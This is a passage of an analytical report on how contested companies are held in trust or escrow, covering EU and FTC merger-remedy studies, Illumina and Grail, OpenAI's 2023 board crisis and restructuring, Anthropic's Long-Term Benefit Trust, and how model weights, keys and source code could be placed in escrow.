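The most detailed evidence comes from the European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU. *Merger Remedies Study* (Kopke, Kraak and colleagues, 2005), written by six of its staff, reviewed 40 of the 91 merger decisions from 1996 to 2000 in which the Commission had imposed conditions. The 40 decisions contained 96 remedies, 84 of which required a company to give up a business or a stake in one. The team held 145 interviews, mostly with sellers, buyers and trustees, and checked the answers against each other and against the case files.

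A remedy counted as effective if, three to five years later, it had achieved its purpose, which for a sale meant that the business was still a viable and effective competitor. The team could judge 85 remedies. It rated 57 per cent effective, 24 per cent partially effective and 7 per cent ineffective, and could not decide about the rest. Other measures in the same study give quite different impressions:

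| Measure, for businesses that were sold | Result | Remedies with data |
|---|---|---|
| Still operating after three to five years | 94% | 84 |
| Buyer would make the purchase again | 88% | 68 |
| Market share had held steady or grown | 52% | 56 |
| Did better than the business the seller kept | 23% | 30 |

Survival is too easy a test, because a business can survive for years as a weak competitor. The buyers' satisfaction is not much better evidence, since a buyer may be happy with a weak business if it was cheap. The loss of market share is more worrying, and most of it came from customers who left around the time of the sale and never came back.

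The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied its own orders twice. The first study, published in 1999, found that 75 per cent of the sales it had ordered between 1990 and 1994 had created viable businesses. The second looked at 90 merger orders from 2006 to 2012, by the FTC's count. For 50 of these, staff interviewed buyers and other companies in the market and collected sales figures. They called an order a success if competition stayed at its pre-merger level or returned to it within two or three years, and a qualified success if the return took longer. More than 80 per cent of the 50 orders met one of these definitions.

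The FTC (2017) reported that its process was "generally effective". All sales of ongoing businesses succeeded, compared with about 70 per cent of sales in which the buyer got only selected assets, such as a factory or a set of products. A voting trust holds a whole company, so it more closely resembles the sales that always succeeded. But the Southern Pacific was in trust for almost five years, while the European sales usually had a six-month deadline.

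The American and European rates should not be compared directly, because the two authorities used different tests. Both authorities also assessed their own work. In Europe, the officials who had handled each merger commented on the report about it. MLex's *FTC merger remedies study provokes plenty of debate* (2017) remarked that the American result "surely surprised no one". The UK Competition Commission's *Understanding past merger remedies* also reviewed the authority's own cases, examining whether each remedy had worked as expected and, if not, why. The findings still have value, and the European study is often hard on the Commission, but the criticisms deserve more trust than the success rates because the authorities were assessing themselves.

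The cases were not a random sample of businesses in custody either, because regulators accept a sale when they expect it to work and block the merger when they don't. Kopke and colleagues chose their cases to balance types of remedy and industries, but left out five whose remedies were unfinished and two that were before the courts. Those slow and disputed cases would have been the most informative about contested transfers. Nearly all the rest came from mergers in which both companies wanted the deal and had offered the sale themselves to get it approved. There was also almost nothing to compare the trustees with, because only four remedies that should have had a trustee lacked one. The team thought a trustee would have helped in all four, which is plausible but is a judgement made in hindsight.

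### How a business decays before it is sold

Poor protection of the business before its sale may have made the remedy less effective in at least 31 of the 84 European divestitures studied (European Commission, 2005). The most common problem, found in at least 26 remedies, was keeping the business separate from its owner. The study listed the interim period before the sale among the points that needed more care.

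Some owners damaged the business. One made key employees sign non-disclosure agreements by threatening to wipe the information on their computers. The business went into bankruptcy protection a few years later and was sold for a fraction of its original value, though the study can't show how much the threats contributed. Other sellers offered customers unusually low prices just before the handover, so the customers stocked up and the new owners had almost no orders for several months. The sellers used that time to promote their own products to the same customers.

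A good trustee could sometimes stop the decline. One seller had stopped promoting several brands it was about to sell, and production fell below 70 per cent of its target. The trustee helped the Commission raise the matter, and the managers relaunched the brands. In another case, a trade union warned that the factories were in disrepair before the trustee had noticed. The trustee investigated with the union and made sure the seller paid for the necessary repairs. Both problems were visible from outside the owner's head office.

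Uncertainty is harder to deal with, because it can harm a business even when nobody does anything wrong. Employees don't know who their next employer will be, and customers don't know whether to renew their contracts. One buyer described the result as "a complete halt of the business". Bonuses for staying were important in at least five remedies, but the team found it hard to tell how well they worked. Some hold-separate managers went back to the seller after the sale, so they may have been thinking about their next job there while they were in charge. The Southern Pacific's officers had a similar problem, because they expected the owner to become their boss.

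Kopke and colleagues concluded that hold-separate managers would have helped in nearly every divestiture, and that the best ones were senior enough to stand up to the seller and stayed with the business after it was sold. This seems right, because a manager whose career depends on the business has a reason to protect it that a trustee paid by the hour lacks.

The separation can do harm if it is too strict. Some sellers could not get the figures they needed to write a sales prospectus, which slowed the sale and prolonged the uncertainty. One seller had to give the buyer guarantees about a business whose current condition it was not allowed to know.

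### Trustees who did not know the business

Owners often appointed trustees late. In sales for which the Commission required a trustee, the owner appointed one within a month only 40 per cent of the time and took more than two months 18 per cent of the time. With a six-month deadline, a two-month delay left the owner unsupervised for the first third of the period. One trustee who started after two weeks found that the owner had already narrowed the list of buyers.

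In 18 of the 36 cases with enough information, the trustee did an inadequate job. Many trustees were investment banks, which know how to sell companies but not how to run them. One bank admitted it lacked the industry knowledge to notice problems. Another, which had previously advised the seller, thought "ensuring viability" was too much to ask of an investment bank and behaved like a sales adviser instead.

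Few trustees examined the businesses closely. They mostly sent questionnaires and held meetings, and seldom checked the answers with employees. Many followed only the financial results, which can look healthy while a company cuts maintenance or loses researchers. No trustee in the study gave the Commission a full report covering output, costs, staff and major contracts. In the American study, some buyers never told the FTC's staff or the monitor about their problems.

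One trustee was an industry expert but still lost track of which assets the business needed, because the business had to be separated from a larger company and he received too little information. Closer supervision costs money and causes arguments. In one 15-month case, the trustee and the companies argued for three months about whether the trustee could attend board meetings that discussed strategy, until the Commission stepped in. The companies said the trustee's participation cost $1 million.

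The trustees' independence was also a problem. The quickest appointment in the study was possible only because the trustee had already worked for the merging companies and had helped them negotiate the remedy. An American accountant who founded a firm specialising in this work complained that others had used monitoring jobs to find new clients. A trustee who hopes for future work from the seller has a reason not to annoy it, even if his contract requires him to be independent.

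The best results came when the owner had to leave a joint venture, usually by selling its stake to its partner. Ten of 13 such remedies were effective, compared with 36 of 64 ordinary sales. The numbers are small, and a joint venture is often easier to separate from its owner. But Kopke and colleagues also point out that the partner knew the business and could protect it before the sale. The partner had money at stake and knew enough to notice neglect, which suggests that a neutral trustee does better when an interested party monitors it.

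### Illumina and Grail

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. In September 2020 it agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, a company it had founded and spun off. Grail was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Grail wanted the deal, but the regulators objected because companies working on rival tests needed Illumina's machines, and Illumina could have charged them more or served them badly.

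The FTC sued in March 2021, and the European Commission opened a full investigation in July. EU law forbids a buyer from completing a merger during the review, but the purchase contract was due to expire in December, probably before the Commission would decide. Illumina completed the purchase anyway on 18 August and promised to run Grail separately.

The Commission replaced that promise with binding terms on 29 October. An independent manager had to run Grail in Grail's own interest, and a monitoring trustee checked compliance. The companies could not share confidential information beyond what an ordinary supplier and customer would need. Illumina had to pay for Grail's operation and development, and Grail had to prepare to operate without Illumina.

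These terms covered most of the failures described in the 2005 study, including the owner's temptation to underfund the business. But they came ten weeks after Illumina had taken full ownership, whereas in a railroad trust the bidder never receives the votes. Bob Ragusa, who became Grail's chief executive that October, had been Illumina's head of operations. Regulators had seen a similar move when Hunter Harrison went from one railroad to another.

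The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022. In July 2023 it fined Illumina €432 million, close to the legal maximum of 10 per cent of turnover, and Grail a symbolic €1,000. The Commission said Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the $300 million reverse termination fee. In December 2023 an American appeals court largely accepted the FTC's case but sent it back on one point. Illumina announced within days that it would divest Grail.

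Illumina spun off Grail in June 2024, distributing most of Grail's shares to its own shareholders and keeping 14.5 per cent. Grail left with about $974 million in cash, which was meant to last roughly two and a half years. After almost three years in custody, it was still operating and had more money than most young biotechnology companies. Its revenue had also grown, from about $56 million in 2022 to $93 million in 2023.

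Grail's value had collapsed, however. Illumina wrote off $3.9 billion of the purchase in 2022 alone, and when Grail's shares began trading, investors valued the whole company at less than the cash it held, evidently because they expected it to spend the money without earning enough back. Custody can't explain the whole loss, because biotechnology shares had fallen sharply since 2021 and the $8 billion price may have been too high from the start. By late 2025 Grail's shares were worth several times their first price, so the low initial valuation was a poor measure of how much of the business had survived.

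Grail cut about 30 per cent of its staff in August 2024, two months after it became independent. The cuts may reveal a weakness in the funding duty. Illumina had to pay for Grail's existing plans, so Grail could keep spending more than it could afford on its own. Such funding can preserve a company's staff and research during a dispute but leave it unprepared to operate without the owner's money.

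On 3 September 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction over Illumina's merger with Grail. The merger was too small by turnover for EU review, and the Commission had taken it on after France and other countries referred it. The court held that countries could not refer a merger they had no power to review under their own laws. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but by then Grail had been independent for ten weeks. Illumina could not simply take it back, and the American case would probably have forced it to sell anyway.

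## Who held control while AI companies were fought over?

No independent trustee appears to have held the votes of a major AI company while its control was in dispute. At OpenAI, a charity's board held the votes both when it dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and when Elon Musk sued the company and tried to buy control of it. An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but it is a permanent part of the company rather than a temporary holder of votes during a dispute.

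### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 investors and employees owned much of OpenAI's business, but a charity controlled it. The charity's directors had no duty to make money for the investors, and a majority of them could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had left that year, leaving six. On 17 November four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

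| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, who has lost his post as chairman, resigns, as do three senior researchers. |
| 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return, and the board discusses it. |
| 19 November | Talks at OpenAI's offices fail. The board appoints Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as chief executive. |
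| 20 November | Microsoft hires Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. In a letter, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns. |
| 21–22 November | The two sides agree on a new board, and Altman returns as chief executive. |

Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal power to dismiss Altman, and a Delaware judge would probably have decided quickly who lawfully ran the company. But the board could not make anyone work for the chief executive it had chosen. Even Murati, its first choice, wanted to rehire Altman, and Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed him, signed the employees' letter.

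Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. It was OpenAI's largest investor, ran OpenAI's models in its data centres, and had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said publicly that Microsoft could continue the work even if OpenAI disappeared. The board might therefore have kept full voting control of a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft went on with the same people and much of the same technology.

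The employees also had money at stake. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that they held valuable equity, and the dismissal put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The charity's directors had no financial stake, which was meant to free them from commercial pressure but did not protect them from people who had one.

Poor preparation may also explain the result. The board told Microsoft almost nothing in advance and gave the staff only a vague reason. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Sutskever and others had compiled a dossier of about 70 pages accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. If the board had shown employees its evidence on the first day, fewer might have signed the letter. Still, 97 per cent of the staff opposed the board, so it would have had to change many minds.

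No neutral party held control of OpenAI during those five days. Nadella mediated, but his company had billions of dollars at stake. The new board came closest to being a neutral holder. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, the economist Lawrence Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director who stayed on from the old board. Altman and Brockman agreed to stay off it. The Dutch court had similarly added three neutral directors at Stork, but a judge chose them. At OpenAI, investors had drawn up a list of possible directors that included Taylor, and any new board had to be one Altman would work for.

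The new board also hired outside lawyers to investigate. In March 2024 the lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish a written report, so outsiders can't judge how well the lawyers tested the old board's complaints.

An independent trustee with the board's powers would have faced the same letter. Having no history with Altman, it might have had more credibility with the staff, and it could have waited for an investigation before deciding anything. But railroad trustees could rely on employees to keep the trains running because the employees couldn't all move to another railroad within a week.

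### Musk bids for a charity

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of it, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by making it part of Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The other founders refused, and he left the board. He started a rival, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI the next year for abandoning its charitable purpose.

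In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the charity would give up control of the business in exchange for shares. On 10 February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, including its control of the business. The charity's board unanimously rejected the offer four days later, and Taylor, by then its chairman, said OpenAI was not for sale.

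Musk could not take the offer to shareholders, because a charity has none. The directors choose their own successors, as the boards of many Dutch foundations do, so a bidder can approach only the people he wants to replace. A voting trust would not have helped him either, because there were no willing sellers.

The offer could still make it harder for OpenAI to buy out the charity's control for much less than Musk had publicly bid. A charity may not sell its assets for less than they are worth, so OpenAI would have to explain the lower price. Two days after making the offer, Musk told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI kept the charity's mission and stopped the conversion. OpenAI later countersued and called the bid a sham. The bid may have been both a real offer and a way to obstruct a competitor.

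The charity did well financially by refusing. In the restructuring that October, it received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and kept the power to choose the company's directors. Its stake has since fallen to 22.5 per cent. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, which would make the stake worth about $190 billion, almost twice Musk's offer. The charity's directors could not have known this in February 2025, and shares in a private company are harder to spend than cash.

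Musk had also asked the federal court in Oakland to block the conversion until his case came to trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, because he had not shown that he was likely to win. She thought it unclear whether the founders' early exchanges had created a binding charitable commitment, and offered him a quick trial that autumn on the central question. The trial took place in spring 2026. No status quo order or similar restraint applied to OpenAI in the meantime, so it could complete the restructuring before anyone had ruled on whether it was lawful.

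### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence on the outcome than the court. American states supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's charity was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so both officials could have gone to court to stop the conversion. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI gave up the idea of ending the charity's control. On 28 October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' profits. The two officials did not object, on terms that included these:

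- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave the shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.
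- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
- Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes to how the company is governed.

The OpenAI Foundation chooses all the company's directors but owns less than a quarter of its shares, so voting control is separate from ownership, as in a voting trust. This arrangement is a weak safeguard if the company's managers and the Foundation disagree, because most of the same people sit on both boards. The rules for defence contractors' trustees are much stricter than the requirement for OpenAI, which had to find only two Foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board.

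The committee's power to halt a release is more unusual, since no railroad trustee could stop a train. The committee can intervene directly in what the company does with its systems, although it has to rely on the company's staff to tell it what those systems can do. Its power covers releases, but the terms do not appoint anyone to keep a model from whoever wins a fight over the company.

OpenAI's new agreement with Microsoft, announced the same day, gave outsiders a narrower job. Some of Microsoft's rights depended on when OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Previously, OpenAI's board would have decided when that had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain from the answer. The new agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. The panel would hold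 no votes or assets, but it would decide whether a condition had been met, which is often what the parties to an escrow fight over.

### The verdict on Musk's case

A nine-person advisory jury heard the case over three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted their finding at once. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to IBTimes Australia. Any harm he had suffered came before those dates, and he did not sue until 2024. The court therefore did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* explains.

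The Free Press Journal reported that Musk had asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. If he had won, the judge would have had to consider undoing a restructuring that was almost seven months old, after investors had put in money relying on it. Quello had made a similar objection to the FCC's use of a trustee at Multimedia. An order in March 2025 to leave the charity's control unchanged would have avoided the problem, but OpenAI might then have struggled to raise money for more than a year because of a claim that eventually failed.

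Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. By the summer, xAI had brought a separate appeal there over its claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets about data centres.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and set up a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this status does not make the directors accountable to anyone except the shareholders. In 2023 the company therefore created a trust to choose some of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company picked the first trustees, and the trustees elect their successors.

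The trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T, and grew in stages. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees could at first elect one of five directors, and later two and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. They also had a right to advance notice of board actions that could significantly affect the business.

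Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed for the listing, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, and generally nothing else | None |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors | None |
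| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | Public investors | One vote a share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the trust's majority is four of seven directors. The co-founders' share was new, and its voting weight adjusts whenever the company issues more stock, so nobody can dilute it. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that each co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides. Four of the seven co-founders can therefore control more than half the votes of a company worth over a trillion dollars.

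A bidder who bought every Class A share would have at most 49.9 per cent of the votes in an ordinary election and could not choose a single director, because the trust would elect four and the co-founders the other three. The Dutch foundations, by contrast, left just over half the votes to a bidder who owned every ordinary share. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the prospectus acknowledges the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or tender offer. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since the shares opened 34 per cent above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

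If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the co-founders' share for nothing. Class A stockholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would keep its majority. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile shareholder could replace only about a third of the directors in any one year, and only in seats the trust does not fill.

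Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serves a different purpose from a voting trust set up for a takeover. Its Class T shares never belonged to an investor, pay no dividends, and are not held pending a purchase or ruling. If two parties claimed to own Anthropic, the trust would have no instructions to hold the company for the winner. The trustees would keep choosing directors according to the company's mission, which might mean opposing both parties.

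The trust might still be useful in such a dispute, because its trustees have no financial stake in who wins. But it could also be one of the parties, for instance if the directors its trustees had appointed wanted to dismiss a chief executive whom the other founders supported. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. They would have to appoint directors who were willing to, as a railroad trustee would.

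### Who can overrule the trust?

Critics have focused on how people other than the trustees could change the trust. Anthropic said from the start that large enough majorities of its shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe for an experimental design and said the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examined the company's charter before the listing. It found that amending the charter to alter the trust required the approval of at least 75 per cent of the board, or four of five directors, as well as a shareholders' vote. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its choices would have had to agree, which is solid protection. The essay expressed more concern about the trust agreement, a separate document that Anthropic had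 not published and that might contain easier ways to weaken the trust.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, presumably exist partly for this purpose. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and the trust to take over only after enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

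The Standard quotes the company as saying that it planned for the end of the Class T shares in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company says its directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired those shares. Those rules offer only modest protection, because in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce them, and directors have wide discretion in balancing profit against the public interest.

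If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given a legal veto to much the same kind of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, popular leaders and their staff. This has some merit, because employees who can vote against a decision may not need to threaten to leave, and a vote has known rules and a clear result. But the trust would be weakest in disputes where nearly everyone inside the company opposes it, which is when an independent body would be most valuable.

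In 2023 Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. That is hard to accept as a general claim. Anthropic's trustees are one step further from the chief executive than OpenAI's directors were, which makes a sudden dismissal less likely. But if the trust's directors did dismiss him, the new share classes would not keep the staff at work or the computers running. Employees and suppliers would have at least as much leverage as OpenAI's had. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal.

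### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government came closest to seeking control of a developer's models in a 2026 dispute over their military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies' production, to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which threatened the company's business with the military and military contractors.

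AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors, records that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that this designation was unlawful retaliation. The government relied on the threat of lost business, as it does with foreign-owned defence contractors, and did not ask for Anthropic's shares or board seats. Anthropic kept operating its own models while the court decided. If the government had used the Defense Production Act, a trustee holding the company's votes would have had little say, because such an order applies to the company regardless of who elects its directors.

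## What would an escrow of an AI system have to hold?

Control of a frontier AI system (one of the most capable in existence) depends on at least seven things, and a voting trust controls only the first.

| What gives control | Can a trustee take it over? | Can the old holder keep a copy? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and board seats | Yes, by a transfer on the company's books | No | A court, or a government with the legal power |
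| Model weights | Yes, as files | Yes, and outsiders may never find out | Nobody, once a copy is in other hands |
| Computing capacity and cloud accounts | Yes if the company owns the machines, otherwise only if the provider agrees | No | The cloud provider |
| Signing keys and administrator access | Yes, but the trustee should replace them | Yes | Anyone with higher-level access |
| Training code and data | Mostly, though some licences may not transfer | Yes | The licensors of data and tools |
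| Key staff | No | No, though they take their knowledge with them | The staff themselves |
| Supplier and customer contracts | Often only with the other side's consent | No | The other side, if the contract allows it |

A signing key is a secret number used to mark software or an instruction as genuine, so that other computers accept it. An administrator account lets its holder open other accounts, change passwords and lock people out. Both serve much the same purpose as the company seals that Nexperia's Chinese managers kept, except that there can be many copies of a key. A trustee who receives the old keys can't know who else has them, and so has to replace them all.

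The shares still matter most legally, because shareholders elect the directors, who can order the staff to hand over everything else. But this authority is of little use if people refuse the order, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

### Cursor changes hands

Cursor is a tool for writing code with AI models, some of which it rents from other companies. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's xAI that February, announced it would buy Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in stock, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters. The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day.

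OpenAI could do this because its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it gave the longest notice the contract allowed but would not provide future models in the meantime. It doubted that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. These are reasonable grounds for distrust, though OpenAI was also dealing with a competitor who had spent two years suing it.

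Cursor could absorb the loss of OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5 per cent of its traffic, and users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had built with its new owner, SpaceX. A company that rented all its models from OpenAI would have had eleven weeks to rebuild its product on other models, and an independent trustee, unlike SpaceX, would have no model of its own to offer.

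Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". But the contract allowed for a change of owner from the start, so OpenAI never promised to be neutral about who that owner was. Suppliers may also restrict access before a sale. According to the newsletter *Access Revoked*, Anthropic restricted another coding tool, Windsurf, in June 2025 amid reports that OpenAI was considering buying it.

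A voting trust might have helped with OpenAI's stated worry, since SpaceX would not have been running Cursor while a trustee held the votes. But some contracts may define a change of control to include putting shares in trust, and a supplier that dislikes the buyer will read the definition broadly. Frontier developers face the same risk from the companies that supply their computing power, so a trustee would need to know the terms on new owners in those contracts before accepting the job.

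### Source code in escrow

Business software customers faced a smaller version of this problem decades ago. A customer usually gets only object code, which a computer can run but people can't easily read or change. The supplier keeps the source code, the version its programmers write, and nobody else can repair the product without it. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (2007), compares object code to a finished meal and source code to the recipe, which would let a customer hire another chef if the restaurant closed.

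In a software escrow, the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who stores it and gives it to the customer if a stated event occurs, usually the supplier's insolvency or failure to maintain the software. Customers often ask for more events. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), an article for technology lawyers, includes a change of control, a purchase by a competitor and the loss of key engineers in its list. Suppliers want a short list and a right to challenge any release, but a challenge can delay the release when the customer most needs the code. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) found that release events are often the most contentious part of the negotiation.

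The deposit has to contain more than code. SCL's article recommends including the compilers (programs that turn source code into object code), other development tools, design documents, any encryption devices, and the programmers' names and contact details. The programmers' details matter because even a complete deposit may be unusable without their help. The supplier also has to send updates, and a careful customer asks for the previous version too in case the newest one has errors.

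The agent or a specialist can then check the deposit. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* describes four levels of checking. At the first level, testers list the files and look for build instructions. At the second, they try to rebuild the software from the deposit, and at the third, they compare the result with the version the customer uses. At the fourth and most thorough level, they run the rebuilt software to see whether it works.

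Deposits do badly in these checks. Iron Mountain reported that of the deposits it received for analysis, more than 76 per cent were incomplete, 92 per cent needed further help from the developer to compile, and 38 per cent had no build or configuration instructions. These figures are undated, come from a company that sold verification, and cover only deposits sent in for analysis. But even if the true rates were half as high, a customer who had never tested its deposit would be taking a serious risk.

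*Source Code Escrow* (Mezrich, 2001) argues that customers may not need escrow at all, partly because agents so rarely release anything. But rare releases are weak evidence that escrow is useless. Raymond notes that customers also use it as leverage over a supplier whose support is poor, and leverage can work without a release. Dutch foundations seldom exercise their options either.

The weights of an AI system are closer to a finished product than to the instructions for making it. Anyone who has them can run the model and adjust it with further training, which is more than a software customer can do with object code. But to build its successor from scratch, they would need the training code and data. A useful deposit would also include the software that runs the model across many machines, the settings it uses and the filters around it. Customers reach most frontier models over the internet,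 and Iron Mountain warns that for this kind of software the deposit must describe the supplier's operating environment and provide for the users' data. Verifying the deposit properly would mean starting the model on other machines and comparing its answers with those of the live service. For a frontier model, that would take a lot of expensive hardware, and the test would be out of date after the next release.

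### When the supplier goes bankrupt

American bankruptcy law once made software escrow unreliable. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company cancel a technology licence it had granted, which left the customer with only a claim for money against an insolvent company. A clause that released the deposit because the supplier had filed for bankruptcy was invalid. The automatic stay, which stops people from seizing a bankrupt company's property, could also prevent the escrow agent from handing over the code. Lawyers advised customers to tie the release to the supplier's failure to provide maintenance rather than to its bankruptcy.

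The U.S. Congress changed the rule about licences three years later with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which created section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. Under that section, a customer whose licence is cancelled in this way may keep the rights it had before the case began, including those under supplementary agreements. The official in charge of the bankrupt company may not interfere with the customer's right to get the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. In return, the customer must keep paying royalties and give up some claims against the supplier.

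The protection in Section 365(n) has limits that would matter for an AI system. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor’s Bankruptcy* (2009) explains that the section applies only in American bankruptcies, and that the supplier no longer has to improve the technology or share later updates. A customer would therefore keep a model that nobody had to maintain. The section protects licensees, and a neutral trustee who stores weights but has no licence to use them would not obviously qualify, so an escrow agreement might need to grant the trustee a licence from the start.

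### Why a copy protects less than a share

An old share certificate carries no vote once the company's ledger names a trustee as the holder, but no ledger controls who can use a model's weights. A company can give a trustee a perfect copy of its model and keep running the original, and the trustee may have no way to discover a third copy in another country. Holding a copy in escrow ensures that whoever wins the dispute will have the model, but it doesn't prevent the loser from having it too.

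The owner doesn't need to steal the weights, and it may not know how many copies it has. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because many teams help build it. It recommends giving access only to those who need it, for only as long as they need it. Developers vary in how well they do this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but it found that some developers had made no public security commitments and that current protection might not stop sophisticated attackers.

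Running a frontier model takes a large number of specialised chips, so a secret copy is less useful to someone who doesn't have them. This hardware requirement protects a trustee much better against a departing founder who kept a copy on a hard drive than against an owner with its own data centres, who is the more likely party to a fight over a frontier developer.

Researchers have tried to make copies useless without permission. One approach, which *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) develops further, alters the model so that its accuracy falls to near-random guessing unless the user supplies a key. But an owner who made the lock may still have the unlocked version. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a stricter design called model locking, in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and an outside body keeps the key. The developer can train and test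 the model, but can't deploy it elsewhere without approval. No readable copy ever leaves the approved machines, which deals with the problem of earlier copies. Model locking has to be in place before training starts, so it can't help in a dispute over a model that already exists.

Another approach is to trace copies. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) proposes that a community jointly own a model and that nobody be able to use it without the community's approval. The model's developers embed tens of thousands of "fingerprints", secret questions to which the model gives distinctive answers, so that the owners can recognise their model in someone else's product. Fingerprints would help a trustee prove that the former owner was selling a copy, but they would not reveal a copy that the owner used only inside its own company.

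### Two keys out of three

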